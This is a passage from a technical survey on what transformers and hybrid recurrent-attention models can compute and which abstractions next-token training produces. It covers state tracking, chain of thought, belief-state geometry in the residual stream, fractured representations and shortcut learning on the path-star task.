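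### Tasks for both kinds of layer

Merrill and colleagues designed a task, called state-based recall, that requires state tracking and recall together. A short program defines a list of bits and five variables, each holding the address of one bit. It then swaps variables $n$ times, and the correct answer is the bit at the address now stored in `a`. If `a` starts at 36 and `b` at 23, and the only swap exchanges them, the answer is the bit at address 23.

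If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this task for every $n$, because the task is the shell game when only one of the five addresses leads to a 1. A recurrent network also fails, and this result doesn't depend on any conjecture. The network reads the list before the program determines which bit to look up, so its state would need room for every bit. But the proof assumes that the state grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

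A hybrid can solve the task by using recurrent layers to carry out the swaps on the addresses, then attention layers to fetch the bit. The opposite order also works, because attention can first fetch all five bits and the recurrent layers can then swap the bits instead of the addresses.

Given enough blank tokens, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, while hybrids of attention and recurrent layers can solve every problem in NC1. In the proof for hybrids, the attention layers use the blank positions to translate the problem into a shell game, which the recurrent layers then solve.

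Merrill and colleagues tested the predictions on small models with four layers. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. These are the accuracies for the best run of each design:

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 swaps | 51% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| State tracking, 128 swaps | 23% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
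| Recall, 32 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96% | 68% | 100% | 50% |
| State-based recall, 4 swaps and 4 bits | 82% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| State-based recall, 128 swaps and 128 bits | 54% | 64% | 100% | 50% |

At 128 swaps or bits, the pattern matches the theory's prediction. The swap matrix also matters as expected. When Merrill and colleagues limited $\beta$ to values too low to reverse signs, the hybrid's accuracy on the largest state-based recall task fell from 100% to 57%.

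The theorem doesn't explain the transformer's 51% at only four swaps, because it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. Four swaps among five variables allow only 10,000 sequences, which a network could memorise. The training was probably at fault. The state-tracking models saw about 640,000 examples, compared with 100 million sequences in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, and their training started with eight swaps rather than four. The other designs learned the task from the same examples, so the test shows that recurrent layers learn state tracking more easily, but it is weaker evidence of where a four-layer transformer's limit lies.

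In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that linear layers add little. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups in large tables, where each result determines where to look in the next table. The text lists the tables in reverse order, with the starting point and the query at the end. A recurrent layer therefore reads the last table in the chain long before it can compute which entry is needed.

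A transformer with $L + 1$ full attention layers can provably solve a task that requires $L$ lookups. A hybrid with $L - 1$ full attention layers can't, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear attention layers after each of them. For two lookups, three full attention layers are enough, but one followed by 4,096 linear attention layers is not. The impossibility proof covers every layer that works as a recurrence, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, and doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

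However, the result applies only to enormous texts. For two lookups, the text must have at least $(Hdp)^{1024}$ tokens, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the length of their vectors and $p$ the number of bits per number. Even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the text would need more than $10^{308}$ tokens. The theorem gives a reason to expect that recurrent layers can't replace attention in long chains of lookups, but it doesn't show that any real hybrid has too few attention layers.

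The two sets of results are compatible because their tasks require different amounts of memory. The shell game has only five things to remember, so a small state is enough, and the difficulty comes from the number of updates. The chain of lookups has few steps, but each one could require any entry in a large table.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. If it writes down the position of the ball after each swap, the next pass starts from that position and processes only one more swap. The model runs all its layers again for each new token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their 2022 theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

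According to earlier work that Ye and colleagues summarise, a transformer of constant size can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm if it writes out enough steps. One of those papers proves, without relying on a conjecture, that a small one-layer transformer can solve the chain of $L$ lookups by writing out its steps, while a small transformer with $L$ layers can't solve it in one pass.

However, the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input's length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with only about $\log n$ steps the model stays within TC0, whereas about $\log n$ layers are enough for the shell game. Each written token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only polynomially many possible sequences of that length, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. A layer passes on much more information because it updates a whole vector at every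 position.

For 1,000 swaps, the doubling construction needs 45 layers and one pass. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs 1,000 passes, which take 25 seconds at 40 tokens per second. Training on written solutions avoids most of this delay, because the steps are already in the text. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a shallow transformer can't use parallel shortcuts such as doubling even if it writes out intermediate steps, so it can't solve their repeated induction task efficiently.

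### Ordinary lengths

None of these theorems shows that a large transformer must fail on a text of normal length. GPT-3 has 96 layers and can read 2,048 tokens. By the formula for state tracking, 49 layers would be enough to play the shell game over that entire context. Merrill and Sabharwal wrote in 2022 that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when $n$ is small.

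The formula shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The model also needs its layers for grammar, facts and everything else in the text. The constructions use an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches and gives the rest nothing. Experiments are needed to determine how much of their depth trained models use.

It is also unclear how often ordinary text requires long chains of updates whose order matters. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that their hybrid needed less data because text contains many small computational tasks, and an architecture that can represent more of them learns more from each token. Their main example of such a task is a program that keeps changing its variables, but the hybrid was behind the transformer on code after the first stage of training and only slightly ahead after the second. If better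 state tracking were the main reason for the hybrid's advantage, one would expect that advantage to be clearest on code.

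## The case that predicting tokens produces abstractions

The number of layers limits what a transformer can compute before each token, and training determines what those layers compute. On the optimistic view, they learn to model whatever produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 podcast that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes the remark and calls the intuition natural but not formal.

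*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defends a philosophical version of this view. It rejects the idea that a language model is a huge table of counts of which words follow which. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in hundreds of languages and by many different descriptions, and what comes next often depends on which bridge is meant. A model that connects these descriptions to one internal variable can apply what it learned from one description to the rest. Beckmann and Queloz expect training to produce variables for things and properties first, then links between them that represent facts, and sometimes a general principle that replaces a long list of facts. They add that a model will not learn a distinction that never improves its predictions.

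### Prediction as compression

The loss also measures how small a file the text could be compressed into using the model. Suppose a sender and a receiver both run the same language model. Before each token they compute the same probabilities, so the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With the best code, a token of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. A model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 15.6 bits per token.

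Better prediction is therefore better compression, and one way to compress data is to find the rule behind it. For example, there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and their sums have 199 possible values, so a plain table of the answers takes about 76,000 bits. The rule that children learn, adding digit by digit and carrying, needs only 200 cases (two digits and a carry of 0 or 1), which fit in fewer than 900 bits, plus instructions for applying them to each column. A network with room for only half the table would have to guess the other answers, so its loss would average 3.8 bits per sum over all 10,000, while a network with the carrying rule would have zero loss.

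This argument depends on limited space. To compare the rule and the table fairly, one has to count the bits that describe the model as well:

$$\text{total length} = \text{bits for the model} + \sum_t -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Training minimises only the second part. If the network can store the full table, the table and the rule both bring the loss on these sums to zero, so the loss does not favour the rule.

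An experiment on modular addition, which Beckmann and Queloz describe in detail, fits this analysis. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

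By then the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It converts $a$ and $b$ into angles and combines them with the formulas for adding angles, such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

A full circle corresponds to 113, so larger numbers wrap around to their remainders. One circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the wrong answer 12, which scores 0.998. On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, the wrong answer would score −0.61. The network adds up the scores from five circles with different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

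Grokking appeared consistently, but only with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Without this penalty, memorising the answers was enough to minimise the loss. Weight decay works roughly like the missing first part of the formula, because it penalises storing a large collection of memorised answers.

Large language models have limited space compared with their training data. At 16 bits each, the weights of Olmo 3 7B provide only about 0.02 bits of storage per training token, so the model can't have memorised more than a small part of the text. But this limit applies to the model as a whole. A table of two-digit sums would take up less than a millionth of its weights, so replacing it with a rule would free hardly any space. A table of six-digit sums would have a trillion entries and could not fit. Even then, the model might not learn the carrying rule, because a set of rough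 shortcuts might also fit and get most answers right.

### Why depth should help

Yoshua Bengio argued in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009) that a deep network can compute an intermediate concept once and reuse it in many later computations, while a shallow one has to build each result separately.

Suppose a model has to answer 20 kinds of question, such as the local language or currency, about 1,000 landmarks in 100 cities. Linking each landmark directly to each answer takes 20,000 associations. If one layer finds the landmark's city and a later layer looks up the answer for that city, the model needs only 1,000 associations for the first step and 2,000 for the second. A new landmark in one of these cities then needs one more association instead of 20. The saving requires depth because the second lookup uses the result of the first.

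For some problems, extra depth makes the computation exponentially smaller. A two-level formula of ANDs and ORs needs about 2.1 billion terms to determine whether the number of ones among 32 bits is odd, while a five-level tree that compares bits in pairs needs 31 small units. But the size of the gap depends on the type of unit, and threshold gates, which are more like the units of a neural network, don't need the extra depth.

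Depth therefore makes shared intermediate concepts possible and sometimes efficient to represent. The argument doesn't show that gradient descent will find them, or that a trained transformer's later layers build on its earlier ones.

### Belief states

A more precise theory specifies what an ideal predictor must track. Suppose someone writes one word in a diary each day. On sunny days she writes "walk" with probability 0.8 and "read" with probability 0.2, and on rainy days these probabilities are swapped. The weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. This process is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state (the weather) changes at random and produces the tokens (the words).

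A reader who knows these numbers but sees only the words can't be sure of the weather. The best the reader can do is to keep a belief state, the probability of each kind of weather given all the words so far. Two matrices contain everything needed to update it:

$$T^{(\text{walk})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(\text{read})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

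The first row is for a sunny day and the second for a rainy one. The entry 0.72 is the probability of "walk" on a sunny day times the probability that the next day is sunny too, 0.8 × 0.9. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row, the new belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\, T^{(x)}}$$

The reader starts with $(0.5, 0.5)$. After "walk", the multiplication gives $(0.37, 0.13)$, and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives $(0.74, 0.26)$. Further words change the belief as follows:

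| Words so far | Probability that the next day is sunny | Probability that the next word is "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| walk | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| walk, walk | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| walk, walk, read | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The order of the words matters as well as their count. If the same three words arrive in the order "read, walk, walk", the probability of sun is 0.77 instead of 0.55.

In this example the belief can be recovered exactly from the next-word probability, but in other cases two different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "0, 1" knows that the random bit comes next. After "1, 0", the observer knows only that the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases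 the next token has a 50% chance of being 0, but the token after it has a 100% chance of being 0 in the first case and a 25% chance in the second.

A predictor that discarded this difference would predict the next token just as well, but it would do worse on the one after. By a theorem from computational mechanics, the field that studies optimal prediction, a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible at every step must keep in its state all the information from the past that bears on the future. This requirement is less clear for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier tokens at every position, so Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test.

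### A fractal in the residual stream

Researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, to predict tokens from a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states and three possible tokens, one matched to each state. Each state produces its matching token about 77% of the time, and the process stays in the same state 90% of the time.

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each of the three letters moves every point into a smaller region of the triangle. Repeating these moves produces shrunken copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. This shape doesn't appear in the training data, so the prediction that it appears in the network is a demanding one.

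To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues ran the trained network on every possible input and fitted a linear probe that maps its activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations from the last layer closely reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the probe, it put every point near the centre of the triangle. If the probe could produce a fractal from arbitrary activations, it would have done so with the shuffled beliefs too.

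In Mess3, beliefs that lie far apart also lead to clearly different next-token predictions, so the process can't show that the network retains more than it needs for the next token. The second process, RRXOR, repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can be in 36 different belief states. Many of these give the same next-token prediction, so RRXOR can show whether the network retains more than that prediction requires.

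For this process, distances between the beliefs fitted from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens.

No single layer contained the full set of RRXOR beliefs, so the fit worked only on the activations of all the layers joined together. Joining them gives the map far more inputs, and the shuffled and held-out tests that Shai and colleagues describe were on Mess3. The evidence about the whole future is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence for the fractal. Shai and colleagues also didn't change any activations, so they can't say whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above.

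Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't inevitable either. Gradient descent found a linear arrangement during training, which is encouraging for researchers because linear probes can detect it.

### How later tokens shape earlier activations

The loss at each position measures only the next token, so it may seem odd that training should produce features useful only later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting up the gradient. For the activation at a chosen layer and position,

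$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

In the text "The Colosseum, which is very old, is in the city of Rome", a model might compute a variable for the city at the token where "Colosseum" ends. The direct part comes from predicting the comma, and knowing the city doesn't help with that. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use this activation through attention. When the model predicts "Rome", attention can retrieve the city from the earlier position, and the derivative passes back along the same path. The shared part comes from every path that avoids this activation. The model uses the same weights at all positions, so if computing the city helps predict the next token somewhere else, the model will tend to compute it here too.

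Rofin and colleagues removed these parts in turn. They removed pre-caching by blocking the derivatives that would flow back through attention to earlier positions, while letting information flow forward as usual. They removed sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest.

They tested two tasks on two-layer models, each starting with ten random tokens. In the first task, the model then has to produce the most frequent token so far. In the second, it has to produce the token that most often came right after "A", which requires a two-layer mechanism like an induction head. Average accuracies on the first answer were:

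| Training | Most frequent token | Most frequent token after "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| Without sharing | 100% | 100% |
| Without pre-caching | 100% | 76% |
| Without either | 96% | 76% |

The mechanism for the second task starts by marking the tokens that follow an "A". Marking them doesn't help predict the next token while the tokens are random, so without pre-caching, training doesn't encourage this step. Removing sharing didn't reduce accuracy, but it made the useful features harder for a probe to read at the early positions. In models trained to play Othello, pre-caching and sharing both supported the representation of squares that had no effect on the next legal moves.

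Pre-caching matters for ordinary text too. On simple children's stories, small models trained without it reached a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models. They typically gave the true token a probability of about 4% instead of 8%. Parts of speech and grammatical roles were almost as easy to read from the activations without pre-caching, so the model could learn simple syntax from the direct and shared parts. A feature for how far the story had progressed depended more on pre-caching.

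Gemma 2, a language model from Google, is too large to retrain in this way. Rofin and colleagues instead switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in the predictions with the KL divergence, $d_j$, a measure of how much the distribution for token $j$ had changed. For a feature at position $i$, they computed the ratio of later effects to the immediate effect:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

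Features related to code and text structure were more common at both extremes of $Q$. In a program, a model often has to keep track of something, such as an open bracket, long before it affects a token.

Another result makes it harder to read such features as signs of planning. Researchers can partly predict tokens several places ahead from a single activation, but features with high $Q$ contributed less to these predictions than other features did. Rofin and colleagues conclude that such predictions are possible mostly because features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

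Their decomposition fills a gap in Beckmann and Queloz's argument. Training will reinforce a distinction even if it helps prediction only at a later token or in another text. But the same mechanism would also reinforce a crude shortcut that helps later, so it explains how features arise but not why they would be abstract.

### A theorem about concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to prove that prediction recovers the concepts behind a text. They assume that a set of discrete variables $c$, such as topic, tense or language, generates both the context $x$ and the next token $y$. The correct prediction is then an average over the possible concepts:

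$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

A language model computes the same quantity from its final vector $f(x)$ and the unembedding matrix, which contains one output vector for each token. Setting the two expressions equal, they derive

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

The list in brackets has one entry for each combination of concepts. $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector, so the final vector is a linear function of the logarithms of a belief state. If two texts differ in only one yes-or-no concept, their vectors should differ along a fixed direction. This would explain why linear probes work and why adding a direction to an activation can change a model's output predictably.

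The result needs several assumptions:

- The model's predictions equal the true probabilities.
- The output vectors of enough tokens point in independent directions.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, so that $\epsilon = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x, y)$ is close to zero.
- For the tokens used in the proof, switching from one to another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known.

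The first assumption is a standard idealisation, and the second is mild. The third and fourth are harder to accept. The third is doubtful because many sentences leave the writer's tone or intention open. The fourth conflicts with the purpose of the theorem because the matrix $A$ is built from differences in what tokens reveal about the concepts. If these differences become very small, the term that carries the concepts can shrink along with the error.

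Liu and colleagues tried to check the assumptions on real models with 27 concepts, including male and female, singular and plural, and English and French. They estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.75, which they describe as small. They then estimated the error by multiplying the differences between tokens by $|\log \epsilon|$, and got less than 0.09 for every concept. But $|\log \epsilon|$ is small because $\epsilon$ is fairly close to 1, while the theorem requires $\epsilon$ to approach 0. The estimate also treats the 27 concepts as if only one could apply at a time, although a word can be both French and plural, so it is weak evidence for or against the assumptions.

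Their other tests went better. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, the direction from one word in a pair to the other lined up with the weights of a probe trained to tell the two apart, and much less with the weights of probes for other concepts. This held when they used separate words for the directions and the probes, and it disappeared when they shuffled the labels. The results support linear representation for simple contrasts between words, although many other theories would predict the same results.

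Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees less than the paper's title suggests. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have 134 million combinations, while $f(x)$ has at most tens of thousands of numbers, so nobody could generally recover the full list of probabilities from the vector. Although Liu and colleagues call the concepts human-interpretable, the proof never uses that property, so it would apply equally to variables that no person could name.

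### From small processes to language

Shai and colleagues experimented with processes that had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They point out that a hidden Markov model can generate any collection of texts if it is allowed infinitely many states. This makes the theory general but removes much of its content, because if every possible text so far counts as its own state, tracking the state only means remembering the text. The theory makes a surprising prediction about a network only when the process has a compact set of states.

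Language probably has too many states for a transformer to represent its beliefs about them in full. Shai and colleagues expect that even a realistic board game would require more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress its beliefs. The theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions the transformer would keep. The compressed beliefs might be a good summary of the situation or a set of cues that usually give the right token.

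Two papers from 2026 bring this work closer to ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave existing large models prompts containing sequences from hidden Markov models. A linear map could read the correct beliefs from the residual stream, and changing those beliefs changed the predictions. The models had to infer the process from the prompt, so this is more impressive than the same result after a million training steps on one process. But the team chose fairly predictable (low-entropy) processes with a distinctive geometry. They also acknowledge a problem with the interventions. Next-token probabilities are a linear function of beliefs (in the diary example, the probability of "walk" is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of sun), so changing the belief also changes the part of it that determines the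 next token, and the model might be using only that part.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment with more realistic data. The researchers steered a text generator through eight hidden states arranged in a ring and trained a second model on the output. In 1,000 new documents, a linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs from the second model's activations. But a control model that had seen the eight states just as often could also estimate the current state fairly well after enough tokens. Recognising a state from a long stretch of text is easier than learning how states follow one another, so a good overall fit may not show that a model has learned the transitions.

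In both experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states because they created them. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of the true states to compare with a model's activations. Games and maps fall between these cases because their states are known but far more numerous than those of a toy process.

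## The case that predicting tokens produces heuristics and tangled representations

Networks with very different internals can make the same predictions, and the loss measures only predictions. Sceptics conclude that low loss is weak evidence of good abstractions. They add that next-token training often rewards a shortcut first, and that the shortcut can then prevent the model from learning anything deeper.

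### Equal predictions from different states

In a text that repeats "a b a c" without end, the token after either b or c is always a. A transformer can therefore produce the same final vector after b as after c and still predict perfectly, although these are different points in the cycle. The difference matters one token later, when the model has to predict b or c, and by then attention can retrieve which of them came last from the earlier positions. A recurrent network can't access earlier positions, so its state has to record the difference straight away.

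Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, turn this point into a proof. Their data consist of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB, and their model uses final vectors of two numbers:

| Text so far | Final vector | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −1) | A or B, 50% each |
| A or B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

No model could predict these sequences better than this one does, but it gives A and B the same vector. Nobody can tell from that vector how the sequence will end, so the vector isn't a belief state.

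Predicting several tokens ahead doesn't necessarily help. In the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, D means the next two letters match and S means they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is A half the time. A model that predicts each position separately therefore has no reason to distinguish D from S.

The proof covers only the vector that leaves the last layer, which later positions never read because attention reads the vectors that enter each layer. In lower layers, training on later tokens can still favor computation at earlier positions, as Rofin and colleagues showed. But a model that could compute the city at "Colosseum" could also retrieve the landmark's name at the final "of" and compute the city there. If enough layers remain, both methods give the same loss, so training on later tokens can favor an early abstraction without requiring one.

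### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce nearly identical images of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Recording one neuron's activation at every pixel gives another image, which shows everything that neuron does.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The software altered the networks behind those images to make the next generation, sometimes adding neurons. Picbreeder set no target image. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the first network's colours.

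In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons produce patchy, irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Changing one weight at a time shows the same contrast. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink, while the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

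Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network has separate mechanisms where one would do, such as a different one for each half of the face. "Entangled" means that changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which resembles a well-written program that defines each function once and reuses it.

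A tidy variable might be spread over many neurons, and looking at them one by one would miss it. So the team also examined combinations of neurons and moved all the weights together in random directions. The evolved network still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one didn't.

A more serious problem is that learning symmetry would not have helped the trained network, because its training data contained every pixel of one picture and left no new cases for a general rule to predict. People also guided the evolution of the other network, and their choices favoured images with regular structure. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary method produced more bloated networks when given a fixed target image and no human guidance. That suggests the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. They haven't tried training one network on many different skulls,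 which would be closer to how language models learn.

Their evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests it didn't use one general procedure for adding objects. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its procedures, or may just have enough separate ones to cover more cases. But if errors count as evidence of fracture and correct answers don't count against it, behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis.

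### When gradient descent separates the parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment on transformers with a different result. The experiment ran five small random processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs its own token. This made 432 tokens, with nothing to show that each one stood for five separate outputs. A network would need 242 dimensions to track all combinations of hidden states together, but only 10 to track each process separately.

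The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. Lack of space doesn't explain this result, because models with 480-dimensional vectors gave similar ones. Weight decay doesn't explain it either, because the team used none. When the team changed the data so that the processes were no longer quite independent, the models still learned separate subspaces first, although this made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later.

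This counts against the idea that gradient descent always tangles independent things together. The result probably differs from the skull's because the five processes varied independently over many sequences, while nothing in the skull ever varied. The experiment is less informative about fracture, since it measured how the network stores the five processes, not how many mechanisms update them. Each process's state also directly affected the next token, so tracking it immediately helped reduce the loss.

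### Forgetting and grokking

Two papers from 2026 test whether tidy representations have practical benefits. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote both of them and the skull paper, so the new papers don't provide independent confirmation.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, study why networks lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Their simplest example is the function $y = |x|$. A network can represent it with one weight $k$ for both halves:

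$$f(x) = k\,\big(\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big)$$

If further training uses only positive $x$ and targets a slope of 1.1, $k$ rises and the negative half changes with it. Training back to a slope of 1 restores both halves. The experiments repeated this cycle many times, then measured the error on the half left out of the further training. Hand-built networks that represented the symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and evolved image networks forgot less than trained copies. The advantage held only when the changes were small and fit the representation. Training toward a slope too far from the current one could break the symmetry even in the hand-built network.

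The test detects entanglement better than fracture. A network with separate weights for positive and negative $x$, $a\max(0,x) + b\max(0,-x)$, would be fractured, but training on positive $x$ would never change $b$, so the network wouldn't forget anything either.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to produce tidy representations by adding a term to the loss. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the main network's activations. The main network must do its own task while keeping those activations easy to compress. Image networks trained this way had visibly more regular neurons.

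They also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. With weight decay alone, one run fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding the autoencoder typically cut the number of steps by a factor of about 12, not counting the autoencoder's own training. Gradient descent can therefore find a regular solution to this problem without the autoencoder, but it takes many more steps. Whether the method would help a large language model is unknown.

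### A task that teaches a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a case in which next-token training not only permits a model to miss the solution but actively leads it away.

In their path-star task, several arms extend from a central point, and the model must give the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Suppose one arm runs from 7 to 3 to 9 and another from 7 to 5 to 2. The input lists the four links in random order, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 2. The correct answer is 7, 5, 2. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one link leads to 2 and only one leads to 5.

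In training, however, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Once it is given the 5, it can find the 2 by looking for the link that starts with 5, which an induction head can do. With longer arms, the same trick works for every point after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements.

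The trick fails only at the first step out of the centre, where the model has to choose an arm. Once the model has learned the trick, only the token for that step still provides useful feedback. To get it right, the model has to link several backward lookups, and if any of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. Hu and colleagues prove that at this point the task is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, a problem on which gradient descent often fails.

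Transformers and Mamba models trained on 200,000 graphs learned the training set perfectly but scored about $1/d$ on new graphs, the same as picking one of the $d$ arms at random. When the experimenters gave the models a random first step, nearly all of them followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the reversed path, from the goal to the centre, greatly improved the results, even for models trained from scratch. So the architecture could represent the solution and gradient descent could find it, but not when the models were trained on the path in its usual order.

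Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training data.

Since Mamba failed too, attention's ability to look back can't be the only cause. It is less clear how often ordinary text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories do, because a writer may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it in the text, but they haven't tested this. A model that can write out intermediate steps could also write the path backwards first, which would make the hard token easy to predict.

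### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

Yann LeCun has argued that errors build up when a model generates one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 87% of 200-token answers contain an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model with 1% error per token has still learned to predict well, and that software could check its output and go back when something is wrong. In the path-star task, the model never learns to predict the first step accurately, so checking its output can't recover an accurate prediction.

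In 2022, LeCun proposed more broadly that networks predict representations instead of raw data. A network that predicts every pixel of a video has to use capacity on details such as the movement of leaves, which a network that predicts representations could leave out. The argument is weaker for text, because a softmax can give every possible next word its own probability. But the token loss still penalises a surprising synonym as much as an equally surprising fact. A network that predicts representations and sets its own targets could make them all the same and predict them perfectly. Token prediction avoids this risk because its targets are fixed.

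Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, combine the two. Their method, NextLat, keeps the usual loss and trains a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final vector from the current one and the next token:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Two terms in the loss penalise the difference between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$, one for the vectors and one for the token probabilities they lead to. In the ACA and BCB example, a model with the same vector after A and B would no longer have the lowest possible loss, because the extra network would have to produce two different vectors after C from the same input.

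Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the final vector is a belief state. This vector determines the probabilities of the next token, and the extra network computes the next vector from the current one and the chosen token, so one could generate the rest of the text without looking at the earlier text again. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vector is readable, and a vector that stored the entire text would also satisfy it.

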